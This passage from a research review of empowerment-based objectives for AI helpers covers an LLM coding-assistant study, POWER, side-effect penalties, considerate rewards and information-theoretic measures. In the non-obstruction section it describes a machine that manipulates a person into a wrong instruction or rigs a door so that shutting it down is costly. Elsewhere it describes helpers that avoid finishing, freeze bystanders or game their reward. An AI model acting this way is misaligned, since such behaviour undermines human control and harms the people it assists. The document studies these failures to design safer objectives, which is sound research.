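*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports tests on 554 competitive programming problems, with a language model playing the programmer. The training data was 4,138 other problems, each with one attempted solution written by another language model. These solutions stood in for human writing, even in training the assistant that people later tried. The baselines were untrained models, some with a limit on suggestion length, and models trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The table gives the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

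| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained to stop at unpredictable text | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The new method came first in all six comparisons, though one margin, 21.8 against 19.8 per cent, is small given standard errors of about 2 points. It also scored highest on a measure that gives a correct program less credit the more the programmer had to read and write. For example, a correct program counts for 0.74 if the programmer reads 1,000 suggested tokens and types 400.

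The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gives an average improvement of 192 per cent over a fine-tuned baseline. In the full results, 192 per cent is roughly the largest gain over any fine-tuned baseline, and gains over the baseline that writes 20 tokens range from 31 to 191 per cent. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version no longer includes the figure.

The results for acceptance rates are less consistent. Short suggestions are easy to accept, whether or not they help. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, it accepted suggestions from an untrained model with a ten-token limit more often than those from the new method, with all three assistants, but solved fewer problems with the untrained model's suggestions.

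The simulation favoured cautious assistants because the simulated programmer was instructed that it could not change code it had already written. Any mistake it accepted therefore stayed in the program, whereas in an ordinary editor the programmer would delete it. No baseline had the programmer working alone, so it is unclear whether the weaker assistants helped at all.

The study with people had 18 participants, who could delete anything they wanted. Each spent 25 minutes on a programming problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with the new method, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

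| Measure | New method | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

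The preference of 14 to 4 has a reported $p$-value of 0.015, which corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.03, so the preference is significant at the 5% level either way. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. When asked which assistant's work they had to delete less often, 17 of the 18 participants named the new one.

The figures also imply that participants accepted about 17 suggestions from the new assistant and about 21 from the other, so they preferred the one that contributed less. This fits the idea that people value an assistant that leaves more to them, but it doesn't show that the predictability score was the reason. The preferred assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people might have liked an assistant just as much if it did the same but stopped at random points. An assistant trained on random lengths did worse in the simulated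 tests, but the study with people had no such control. The study also reports preferences, acceptance and deletions, but not whether people solved the problem sooner or ended up with more influence over the program.

All the tests used competitive programming, where a short specification defines what the program must do. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* acknowledges that everyday code may need a better estimate of what a programmer will write next. It also proposes the same approach for writing assistants and for agents that carry out steps the person would predictably have taken.

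For general conversation, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a reason to look for such a signal. Companies commonly train chatbots with a preference model, which scores replies by how much people tend to like them. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out replies that could disempower the user, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce several replies to each, and ranked the replies with a standard preference model. The model sometimes ranked a disempowering reply highest when a harmless one was available. The paper suggests that people may favour such replies in the short term, and recommends preference models that explicitly include empowerment. The predictability of the user's next token would be a poor measure of empowerment, because a person who has handed a decision to a chatbot may still type something unpredictable.

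## How can sampled goals be used to help others or avoid harming them?

The remaining substitutes for empowerment score a state by the assisted agent's average prospects across a goal family, the set of goals its designers think it might have:

$$\bar V(s) = \sum_g P(g)\,V_g(s).$$

Here $P(g)$ is the probability the designers assign to goal $g$, and $V_g(s)$ is its attainable value, the return the agent could expect from state $s$ if it pursued $g$. This is Arrow's formula for valuing a menu, applied to an agent that may need many steps to get what it wants. Suppose the agent in the door example is equally likely to want any one of three apples, two on its own side and one beyond the door, each worth 1. The average attainable value is 2/3 with the door shut and 1 with it open, so the helper opens the door.

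When there are too many goals to sum over, a program draws some at random and averages over those. The sample can miss rare goals. If only one goal in a hundred requires the door to be open, a sample of 20 has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such goal, and a helper trained on that sample has no reason to open the door.

### Attainable value as a measure of power

Turner and colleagues use this kind of average to define a single agent's power, which they write in capitals. For a distribution $D$ over reward functions,

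$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

where $V_R^*$ is the value of the best policy for reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent collects the reward of its present state whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns a discounted total, which would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, into a weighted average reward per step.

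Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2. If it can also move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. If the other state always sends it straight back, its POWER is about 0.59 with a discount factor of 0.9, because the agent can collect a better reward there only every other step. In both of the last two cases, the agent can reach two states in one step, so counting those states doesn't reveal the difference in POWER.

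POWER shares a weakness with long-horizon empowerment. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, which gives a helper little reason to prefer one state over the other.

The result also depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal is to be in one particular state, that state has the highest POWER, even if the agent can never leave it. The theorem on options in the fourth section avoids this dependence by comparing whole orbits of reward functions, but a helper needs a number for each state, so its designers must choose a distribution.

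### Protecting one's own abilities

Several methods use sampled goals to stop an agent from damaging its surroundings while it works. All of them rely on the fact that damage usually makes some later task harder. Relative reachability penalises the agent when it becomes less able to reach other states, on average, than it would have been under some baseline. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well the agent could do on a set of extra reward functions, which may be random. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead add a reward for being able to complete a possible next task:

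$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Task $i$ is to reach one particular state, $F(i)$ is the probability of that task, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach that state from $s$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count, and $D(s)$ is $1$ when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that.

Krakovna and colleagues give every state the same probability of being the next goal. When each action has only one possible result, the sum becomes a count of reachable states, with distant states counting for less, divided by the total number of states. On the open floor from the second section, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's own cell counts for 1, each of the four cells next to it for 0.9, and each of the eight cells two steps away for 0.81. These 13 cells add up to 11.08 before the division.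 The score has no fixed cutoff on distance, but it still counts ten nearly identical states as ten goals.

An agent with this reward may also interfere with other people. If someone in the room is eating, every future task that involves the food will soon be impossible, so the agent has an incentive to take the food away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's position with the one it would have been in under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing from the start. In a deterministic environment, each task then contributes the smaller of its values in the two positions, so the agent gains nothing by saving food that would have been eaten under the baseline. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, and in their gridworld tests the agent avoided both side effects and interference.

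All three methods protect the agent's own abilities. This often protects other people too, since no one can use a broken vase. But a robot that leaves a building with the only key can still go anywhere, while nobody else can get in. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, therefore define side effects by how they change other agents' ability to act, and compute plans that minimize them.

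A helper that averages over another agent's goals instead of its own must know what that agent can do. It may also still have a reason to interfere. For example, a person who eats food can't use it later, so a helper that protects the person's future options has a reason to take the food away, unless its designers add a baseline.

### Rewards for considering others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give a helper with its own task a reward for the state in which it leaves the world. In their basic setting, the helper works alone until it reaches a final state, and other agents then act. The helper has a set of possible value functions $V$ with probabilities $P(V)$. Each may belong to a different agent or represent a different goal of the same agent, so the helper doesn't need to know how many others there are. At every step it receives $\alpha_1 r_1$,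 its own task reward times a weight. On reaching a final state $s'$, it also receives $\gamma\alpha_2 F(s')$, where the weight $\alpha_2$ sets how much others matter and $F$ takes one of three forms:

- The average is $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$.
- The worst case is the lowest $V(s')$ among all value functions with positive probability.
- The no-negative-change form is $\sum_V P(V)\min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big)$, where $s_0$ is the state in which the helper started.

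Without discounting, the basic reward of Krakovna and colleagues is a special case of the average. The value functions in the average, however, need not be optimal. They can describe what the other agents would actually achieve, which avoids giving credit for outcomes that only a perfect agent would find.

A made-up example shows how the three forms differ. A toy lies at position 8 in a corridor, and five agents will later enter at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Each agent loses 1 point for every step to the toy. The helper can leave the toy anywhere in the corridor, and the example ignores the helper's effort.

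| Toy left at | Average steps | Most steps for any agent | Average steps, with no credit for improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 | 2.4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Position 5 | 3.8 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Position 8, where it was | 5.6 | 8 | 5.6 |

A helper with the average reward moves the toy to position 2, near most of the agents. With the worst-case reward, it moves the toy to position 5, halfway between the two ends. With the no-negative-change reward, it leaves the toy where it is, because any move would add steps for some agent and the helper gets no credit for the agents it helps.

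Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in a gridworld where agents play with a doll and leave it for the next agent. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 10$, the helper put the doll near most of the other agents under the average reward, and as close as possible to the furthest agent under the worst-case reward. Under the no-negative-change reward, it left the doll in place because moving it would have harmed one agent.

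Each form has weaknesses. The average allows a large loss for one agent if enough others gain. The worst-case form treats all probabilities above zero alike, so a single far-fetched goal in the family can determine everything the helper does. The no-negative-change form still permits harm if the helper does enough good to offset it, for instance by breaking a tool but leaving finished parts that save the next agent the same amount of work. It also compares the outcome with the starting state rather than with what would have happened anyway, so the helper gains by stopping someone who is about to use up a resource that others might want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave other baselines to future work.

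### How much weight should others get?

The effect of the weight is clearest in an experiment with a single shared key. Two agents each have to collect wood and a hammer, unlock a factory, make a box and leave. They act at the same time, and the second follows a fixed routine. Both lose 1 per step, and the second gets an extra penalty of 100 if it can't finish. Because the agents overlap in time, the helper receives its own reward plus $\alpha_2$ times the second agent's reward at every step, instead of a payment at the end. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report these results with $\alpha_1 = 1$:

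| Weight on the second agent | Helper's behaviour | Helper's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From about 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the helper's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once the weight exceeds 1/90, about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first lowers the helper's reward by 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile only when the weight is above 1. The first threshold is low partly because the experimenters chose a large penalty for failure.

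In a version where the second agent arrived after the helper had left, the helper could also carry extra materials to the factory. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained it with 700 weights between 0 and 7. As the weight rose, the helper went from returning the key to hauling wood for the next agent. The total reward was highest at a middle weight, because beyond that the helper did work that the next agent could have done with the same effort or less.

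Designers can also give each agent its own weight. In another small grid, the helper and a passer-by both want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. The helper gives itself and the passer-by a weight of 1. It crosses the garden if the owner's weight is 0 and walks around if it is 1. If the owner's weight is 10, the helper builds a fence, losing 50, and the passer-by has to take the long way too. Building the fence is worthwhile when the owner's weight exceeds $(50 + d)/20$, where $d$ is the number of extra steps the passer-by must take. A high weight on one agent can thus lead the helper to make another agent worse off, even though it gives weight to both.

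An alternative inspired by Rawls is to reward the helper according to the lowest weighted return among the agents, so that it helps whoever ends up worst off. A larger weight then gives an agent more priority only if returns are negative. If two agents have returns of 10 and 8 and weights of 1 and 2, their weighted returns are 10 and 16, so the helper attends to the first agent, although the second is worse off and has the larger weight.

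When nobody can supply value functions, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest counting the skills that others could still use. In their test, a helper leaves a mail-room key that five agents may later need, but some storage places are off limits to some of them. With weights of 1, 5 and 25 on the agents' access, the helper left the key where 40, 80 and 100 per cent of them could get it. The weight determines how many extra steps the helper will take to improve access. Raising it from 40 to 80 per cent is worth two extra steps at a weight of 5, but less than one at a weight of 1.

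### Why the helper may never finish

In the basic setting, the helper receives a reward for its effect on others only when it finishes. If the others are likely to have negative returns, the helper can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Suppose each further step gives it a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next agent's expected return is −33. With both weights at 1, finishing on the next step is worth $-1 - 0.9 \times 33 = -30.7$, while never finishing is worth −10, so the helper doesn't finish.

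Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the helper has some policy that is certain to finish. Going on forever then gives a total reward of negative infinity, which is worse than any finite penalty. None of their experiments use discounting.

The reward of Krakovna and colleagues doesn't create this incentive, since their goals give a reward of 1 or 0 and no future value is negative. They also give the agent a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the future-task reward at every step before the end. The discounted sum of these fractions over unlimited time equals the full reward, so an agent gains nothing by waiting in a state where it could finish.

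### Where do the goals come from?

In the experiments with considerate helpers, the other agents learned their tasks first or followed a given routine, and the helper used their true value functions, rewards or skills. The results therefore show the effects of the rewards only when the goal family is right. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could obtain the distribution by watching the environment, becoming familiar with it over time, running simulations or asking many people. They acknowledge that they have not worked out how to obtain a realistic distribution or compute with one, and that if the distribution is wrong, designers may believe a helper is protecting people when it isn't.

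Sampling goals uniformly from the possible states requires no knowledge of anyone's actual goals, but the result depends on how the designers divide the world into states, as a plain count does. Random rewards have the same problem unless similar states receive similar rewards.

An average over sampled goals also depends on the scale of their rewards. If one goal has a maximum reward of 1,000 and another has a maximum of 1, the first dominates the average. Giving every goal a reward of 1 on completion avoids this within one agent's family of goals, but there is no agreed way to compare the rewards of different people.

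In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) criticise considerate rewards for assuming that the helper knows the possible reward functions and has a fixed weight for each agent. Their agent infers the other agent's reward from that agent's behaviour and rescales it to match its own reward. It also changes the weight with the situation, becoming more selfish when an action would benefit the other agent much more than itself, so that it doesn't let a predator eat it, for example. But inferring rewards has the difficulties described in the first section.

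Even a good goal family can fail to detect when a helper harms people's knowledge. If the helper moves a key and someone doesn't know where it is, they may fail at all their goals even though every goal is still attainable. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) show that an existing method for avoiding physical side effects can also avoid some side effects on knowledge, but they regard the general problem as open.

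### Leaving every goal at least as attainable

In an average, gains on some goals can make up for losses on others. Alexander Turner, who led the work on POWER, proposed a criterion in 2020 that rules this out. A machine is non-obstructive for a set of goals if a person pursuing any one of them would do at least as well with the machine on as with it off:

$$V_g(\text{on}) \ge V_g(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } g \text{ in the set}.$$

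Suppose a person could achieve 0.5 on each of three goals without the machine, and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 with it. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.63, but the machine obstructs the third goal. The score under the no-negative-change form reflects this loss, falling from 0.5 to 0.37. If the baseline were what the person could achieve with the machine off, this score would be highest exactly when no goal had lost anything, which is what non-obstruction requires.

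The criterion is so strict that it forbids a machine from telling someone about a plan that would raise their prospects for one goal from 0.4 to 0.9 if hearing about it would lower their prospects for another from 1 to 0.99. It is also hard to apply, since checking it requires knowing how the person would behave under each goal.

*Human Control* (2023) applies the idea to a machine that a person can shut down. For any change in the person's goal that leaves them just as watchful, the machine is non-obstructive if and only if it both always shuts down when told to and ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse, given the information they have.

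Serving the person's present goal is not enough. *Human Control* describes a machine that manipulates a person into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, which is what the person really wanted. If the person later came to want obedience for its own sake, the machine would do worse than if it had shut down.

Non-obstruction still has a loophole, because a machine can make itself indispensable. A helper could rewire the door in our example so that it locks permanently if the helper is ever shut down. Letting the helper continue would then be better for almost every goal, so the helper would come out ahead in the comparison, even though the person would be worse off than before it arrived. *Human Control* closes the loophole by also requiring that the person can always shut the machine down without a loss.

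### When the other agent has goals too

POWER, as defined above, applies to one agent in a fixed environment. Edouard Harris extended it to a simulated human and a machine that learns much faster. For each of many sampled goals, the human learns the best policy while the machine is inactive. The machine then learns the best response to that policy for a sampled goal of its own. The human's POWER is how well these policies do, on average, once the machine is acting.

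On a three-by-three grid, the human and the machine had identical POWER in every state when they had the same goals. When their goals were independent, their POWER had a correlation of about −0.5, so the human tended to have less power in states where the machine had more options. With Harris's method of mixing shared and independent goals, the correlation between their goals had to reach about 0.2 before this conflict disappeared. This suggests that a helper with its own task may harm the human even if that task is unrelated to the human's goals.

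The result depends heavily on the family of goals. The two agents could pass through each other, so neither could block the other. But the rewards were drawn separately for each of the 81 combinations of their positions, so every goal depended partly on the other agent's position. Had each agent cared only about its own position, neither could have affected the other's POWER. In a later experiment on a larger grid, Harris did not let the agents share a cell, and the conflict became stronger.

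### Harm to bystanders

After the four hand-made grids described in the fifth section, Yang and colleagues measured how often helpers harm a bystander in 400 randomly generated layouts. They used effective empowerment as the score rather than attainable value, but any score that leaves the bystander out has the same problem.

Each layout is a grid of five by five cells with walls and boxes. The assisted agent and the bystander walk to their own goals, earn 1 on arrival and then get new goals. Yang and colleagues trained one helper to raise the assisted agent's empowerment and another to infer its goal and act on it. They measured the bystander's loss as

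$$D_B = J_B(\text{random helper}) - J_B(\text{trained helper}),$$

where $J_B$ is the discounted sum of the bystander's empowerment over an episode, looking three steps ahead. A positive $D_B$ means that the bystander had less influence with the trained helper than with one that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, with 100 layouts in each row.

| What the helper can do | Raises the assisted agent's empowerment | Infers the assisted agent's goal |
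|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The empowerment helper harmed the bystander in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, and the goal-inferring helper in 49 to 96 per cent. The differences between the helpers are small enough to be due to chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. Since both helpers faced the same layouts, the harm depends on what the helper is trained to do as well as on the layout.

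The percentages count how often the bystander lost influence, but not how much. Any loss counts, so a helper that benefited and harmed the bystander equally often would score about 50 per cent. Most of the rates are near 50 per cent, and only the 96 per cent rate is far above it. The layouts were also atypical, because the generator always placed the assisted agent in a confined spot with boxes beside it.

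Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring helper freezes the bystander because the bystander's movements disturb the path to the inferred goal. The empowerment helper has less reason to freeze it, since its score already assumes that the bystander moves at random. This can't be the whole explanation, because a helper trained on empowerment also learned to freeze the bystander in the earlier hand-made grid. The comparison with a random helper may also have lowered the rate, since a random helper that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so.

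In one of the layouts with the highest losses, the helper pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the helper arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stayed in it. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the helper never moved the box blocking it, because the assisted agent didn't need that corner. A rule against causing new harm would not have freed this bystander.

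One way to avoid harming a bystander is to include its empowerment in the helper's objective. Yang and colleagues trained a helper on the equally weighted sum of the assisted agent's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in the 106 layouts from the fifth section where the original helper had reduced the bystander's influence. The new helper increased the bystander's empowerment relative to the original in 52 per cent of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the assisted agent earned significantly less.

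There is no neutral way to choose the weights, and the helper has to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic when there are many bystanders. A sum also rewards the helper as much for improving the bystander's position as for helping the assisted agent. A no-negative-change term would stop rewarding the helper once the bystander had as much influence as under the baseline, so the assisted agent might lose less. Yang and colleagues tested only the equal-weight sum.

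## When do option counts disagree with empowerment?

A helper trained on one of these substitutes will act like a helper trained on empowerment only if both scores are high in the same situations. They often are, but they differ when the agent's moves have noisy results, when the agent has already decided what to do, or when someone else decides where it ends up. For a single step, a short derivation shows the size of the difference.

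### The relation over one step

Let $A$ be the assisted agent's next action, drawn from its own policy $\pi$, and let $S'$ be its next state, with the helper's behaviour averaged in as in the first section. The information that the action carries about the next state is

$$I_\pi(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

The term $H(S')$ is entropic choice for one step. The term $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once one knows the action, so it measures the noise in the agent's moves. If the policy gives every action some probability, then

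$$I_\pi(A;S') \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_1(s) \;\le\; \log_2 DC_1(s).$$

Empowerment is at least $I_\pi(A;S')$ because it is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, and the agent's own policy is one of them. It is at most the logarithm of discrete choice because information about the next state can't exceed the entropy of that state, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible states. Only the upper limit needs the condition on the policy. For example, an agent that has four moves, each to a different cell, but always goes left has a discrete choice of 1, whose logarithm is 0, and an empowerment of 2 bits.

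*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls $I_\pi(A;S')$ on-policy empowerment. It is the one-step case of what the first section called effective empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the amount by which it falls short of empowerment the capacity margin. Entropic choice therefore differs from empowerment in two ways:

$$EC_1(s) = \mathcal{E}_1(s) + \underbrace{H(S' \mid A)}_{\text{noise}} - \underbrace{\big(\mathcal{E}_1(s) - I_\pi(A;S')\big)}_{\text{capacity margin}}.$$

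Noise raises entropic choice relative to empowerment, and the capacity margin lowers it. The two effects can cancel. Suppose an agent can take either of two corridors. Each corridor leads to two rooms of its own, and the agent ends up in one of them at random. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose the corridor but not the room. If it always takes the left corridor, its entropic choice is also 1 bit, but only because the room is random.

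### When the measures coincide

If every action has one certain result, the noise term is zero, so entropic choice equals effective empowerment. In this case, the logarithm of discrete choice equals empowerment if the agent might take any action, as noted in the second section. Entropic choice equals empowerment only if the capacity margin is also zero, meaning that the agent's policy makes all the reachable states equally likely.

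Franzmeyer and colleagues state that empowerment becomes equal to entropic choice when transitions are deterministic. Their result holds for effective empowerment, because they replace the most favourable distribution over actions with the agent's own policy, which removes the maximum from the definition. Without that replacement, the two quantities can differ in a deterministic world, even when the agent chooses evenly among its actions. For example, the random agent in the dead end of the second section has an entropic choice of 0.72 bits and an empowerment of 1 bit.

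In a deterministic world, entropic choice is never larger than empowerment, so a helper that raises entropic choice also raises a lower bound on empowerment. Noise removes this guarantee. A helper that acts at random adds noise, because it makes the results of the assisted agent's moves uncertain even when the environment follows fixed rules.

### When actions react to events

Over several steps, the same inequalities hold if the agent chooses all its actions in advance, but they can fail if it reacts to what it sees along the way.

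Suppose a lift goes to one of two floors at random. A display announces the floor, and the agent presses the matching button out of habit, although the buttons are disconnected. In recorded data, the button and the floor always match, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit, but the agent's empowerment is 0 because the buttons do nothing. The random choice of floor is a common cause of the button press and the destination. The 2013 introduction *Empowerment* therefore allows calculating empowerment from recorded data only if one can rule out common causes and any influence of the outcome on the action.

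Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this error with directed information, a measure that the information theorist James Massey introduced for channels with feedback. At each step it counts only what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states have already revealed:

$$I(A \to S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1}).$$

In the lift, the display has already revealed the floor by the time the agent presses a button, so the sum is 0.

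Reacting can also give an agent influence that the original definition of empowerment misses. Suppose the buttons do work, but the lift rewires them at random after the agent gets in, and a display shows which button now leads to which floor. If the agent had to pick a button beforehand, it would reach each floor half the time whichever button it picked, so its empowerment under the original definition is 0. An agent that reads the display can go to either floor, and the closed-loop version gives it 1 bit. The logarithm of the count is also 1 bit, so here it describes the agent's position better than the standard formula. According to the 2013 introduction, feedback should make little difference in most scenarios, but the lift is an exception.

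*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) handles reactions by replacing sequences of actions with skills, each a complete rule for responding to events. For example, "go to the upper floor" is one skill, whichever button it turns out to require.

A fair comparison must also use the same outcomes for the option count and for empowerment. An agent that can stay or switch between two rooms at each of three steps can end in two places but can follow eight different paths. Closed-loop empowerment is computed over whole paths and equals 3 bits, while the logarithm of the number of final rooms is 1 bit. Neither noise nor the agent's policy causes this difference.

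### Noise that looks like choice

The table works through three one-step cases with four actions each. All figures are in bits.

| Case | Logarithm of the count | Entropic choice | Entropy of the action | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action leads to its own cell, and the agent chooses evenly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Every action lands at random in one of eight cells, and the agent chooses evenly | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
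| Each action leads to its own cell, and the agent takes one action 97% of the time and each other 1% | 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 2 |

When moves are deterministic and the policy chooses each action equally often, all the measures agree. Salge and colleagues give a value of 2 bits for four actions that reliably lead to four different outcomes. If every action instead moves the agent to one of eight cells at random, the agent has twice as many possible destinations but no control over which one it reaches. Measured in bits, the count and entropic choice then rise from 2 to 3, while empowerment falls to zero.

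The measures also disagree under milder noise. Suppose each of the four moves leads to a different cell, but the agent sometimes slips and lands in one of the other three cells with equal probability. If the agent chooses each move equally often, entropic choice stays at 2 bits however often it slips, and so does the logarithm of the count. Empowerment falls to 1.37 bits when the agent slips 10 per cent of the time and 0.64 bits at 30 per cent. At 75 per cent it is 0, because all four moves then have the same distribution of results.

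An example from Ji and colleagues shows that noise can reverse a ranking. From one state, an agent can reach either of two targets with certainty. From another, it can aim at any of three, but it hits the intended target only 77 per cent of the time and each of the others about 12 per cent. The state with three targets has the higher option count. It also has the higher entropic choice, 1.58 bits against 1, if the agent aims at all three equally often. But the example's probabilities give it an empowerment of only about 0.57 bits, against 1 bit for the state with two targets, so empowerment ranks it lower.

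This gives a helper a bad incentive. Suppose the helper can switch on a machine that scatters the agent across eight cells whenever the agent tries one of its four moves. A helper rewarded for entropic choice gains one bit by switching the machine on, even though the agent loses all control over where it goes. Conditioning on the helper's actions doesn't prevent this, because switching on the machine is a single known action and the randomness that follows comes from the machine.

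A stricter count avoids the problem but creates another. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the set of states that an agent can reach with probability 1 in exactly $t$ steps. If there are $k$ such states for one step, empowerment over that step is at least $\log_2 k$, because the agent could choose evenly among the actions that lead to them. Under this count, the helper would gain nothing from the machine, since no cell would be certain. But an agent that slips 10 per cent of the time has no certain destinations either, so the strict count gives it zero, the same score as an agent whose moves are completely random.

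### An agent that has made up its mind

In the last row of the table, the agent has as much control as in the first row, but it has a clear preference. Its empowerment, which depends on what it could do, stays at 2 bits, while its entropic choice falls to 0.24 bits because that measure depends on what the agent actually does.

Agents that pursue goals competently tend to have low entropic choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that a person's policy for attaining a given goal typically has low entropy, or zero entropy if the person is fully rational, while the distribution that maximises the information in empowerment typically has high entropy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues draw the same contrast and add that the capacity margin does not indicate a fault in the person's behaviour. Low entropic choice can therefore mean either that the agent is trapped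 or that it is free and pursuing a particular goal.

The size of the gap depends on which policy the designers use to calculate entropy. Suppose the agent has one of four equally likely goals, each requiring a different move, and always makes the right one. To an observer who doesn't know the goal, each move has a probability of one quarter, so the policy averaged over goals has an entropy of 2 bits, which agrees with empowerment. The agent's actual policy, with its goal fixed, has an entropy of 0. In the foraging and tag games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used the actual policy of an agent trained on one task. Averaging over goals would have removed this source of error, but it requires a list of possible goals and a model of how the agent would pursue each, which their method was meant to avoid.

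A helper rewarded for the entropy of another agent's policy can gain by keeping that agent undecided, as with the shut door in the fifth section. This is an inference from the formula, and no experiment described here shows a helper doing it. Suppose that in the foraging game the agent has one apple to its left and one to its right, and needs the helper to collect either. Moving towards either apple is worth 3 more than each of the agent's other three actions. As in the fifth section's tag example, the agent chooses an action worth $v$ with probability proportional to $e^v$. While the helper stays equally close to both apples, the entropy of the agent's next action is 1.40 bits. Once the helper heads for the left apple, moving right loses its extra value and the entropy falls to 0.98 bits.

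The helper therefore loses 0.42 bits at each step of the approach by helping. It may still help if collecting an apple leads to higher scores later, and in the actual foraging experiment the trained helper did bring the agent to its apples. Effective empowerment calculated from the agent's actual policy creates the same incentive against helping, because it equals entropic choice in a deterministic world. Empowerment doesn't create this incentive, because it doesn't depend on which actions the agent prefers.

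The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* has a stronger justification for its substitute, the entropy of the programmer's next action. This entropy is an upper limit on effective empowerment, so a low value guarantees low empowerment, though a high value guarantees nothing. If the programmer's next token is almost certain, their choice of that token carries almost no information about the finished program, and the assistant can write it with little loss of empowerment. The guarantee covers only what the programmer would probably have typed, not everything they could have typed, so it matters that they can reject the suggestion.

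### Distance in place of number

Outcome variance can disagree with the other measures even when nothing in the environment is random and the agent is undecided, because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose an agent on a line is equally likely to end 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right in one state, and on any of five adjacent marks, one metre apart, in another. Outcome variance is higher in the first state, although the second has more possible outcomes.

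| Possible end points, in metres | Count | Entropy, in bits | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 and 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 100 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 | 5 | 2.32 | 2 |
| −10, 0 and 10 | 3 | 1.58 | 67 |

Variance is 50 times higher for the two distant outcomes, while the count, entropy and empowerment are higher for the five adjacent ones. The count is the better guide if the agent needs to stop at one exact mark, but variance is better if neighbouring marks are interchangeable for the agent, for the same reason that two distinct outcomes are better than ten near-identical ones in the fourth section.

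The last row shows a defect in variance that doesn't depend on the agent's goals. Giving the agent a third possible end point halfway between two distant ones reduces the variance by a third, because the new point lies at the average. A helper rewarded for variance would have a reason to block the middle option, although the agent loses nothing by having it.

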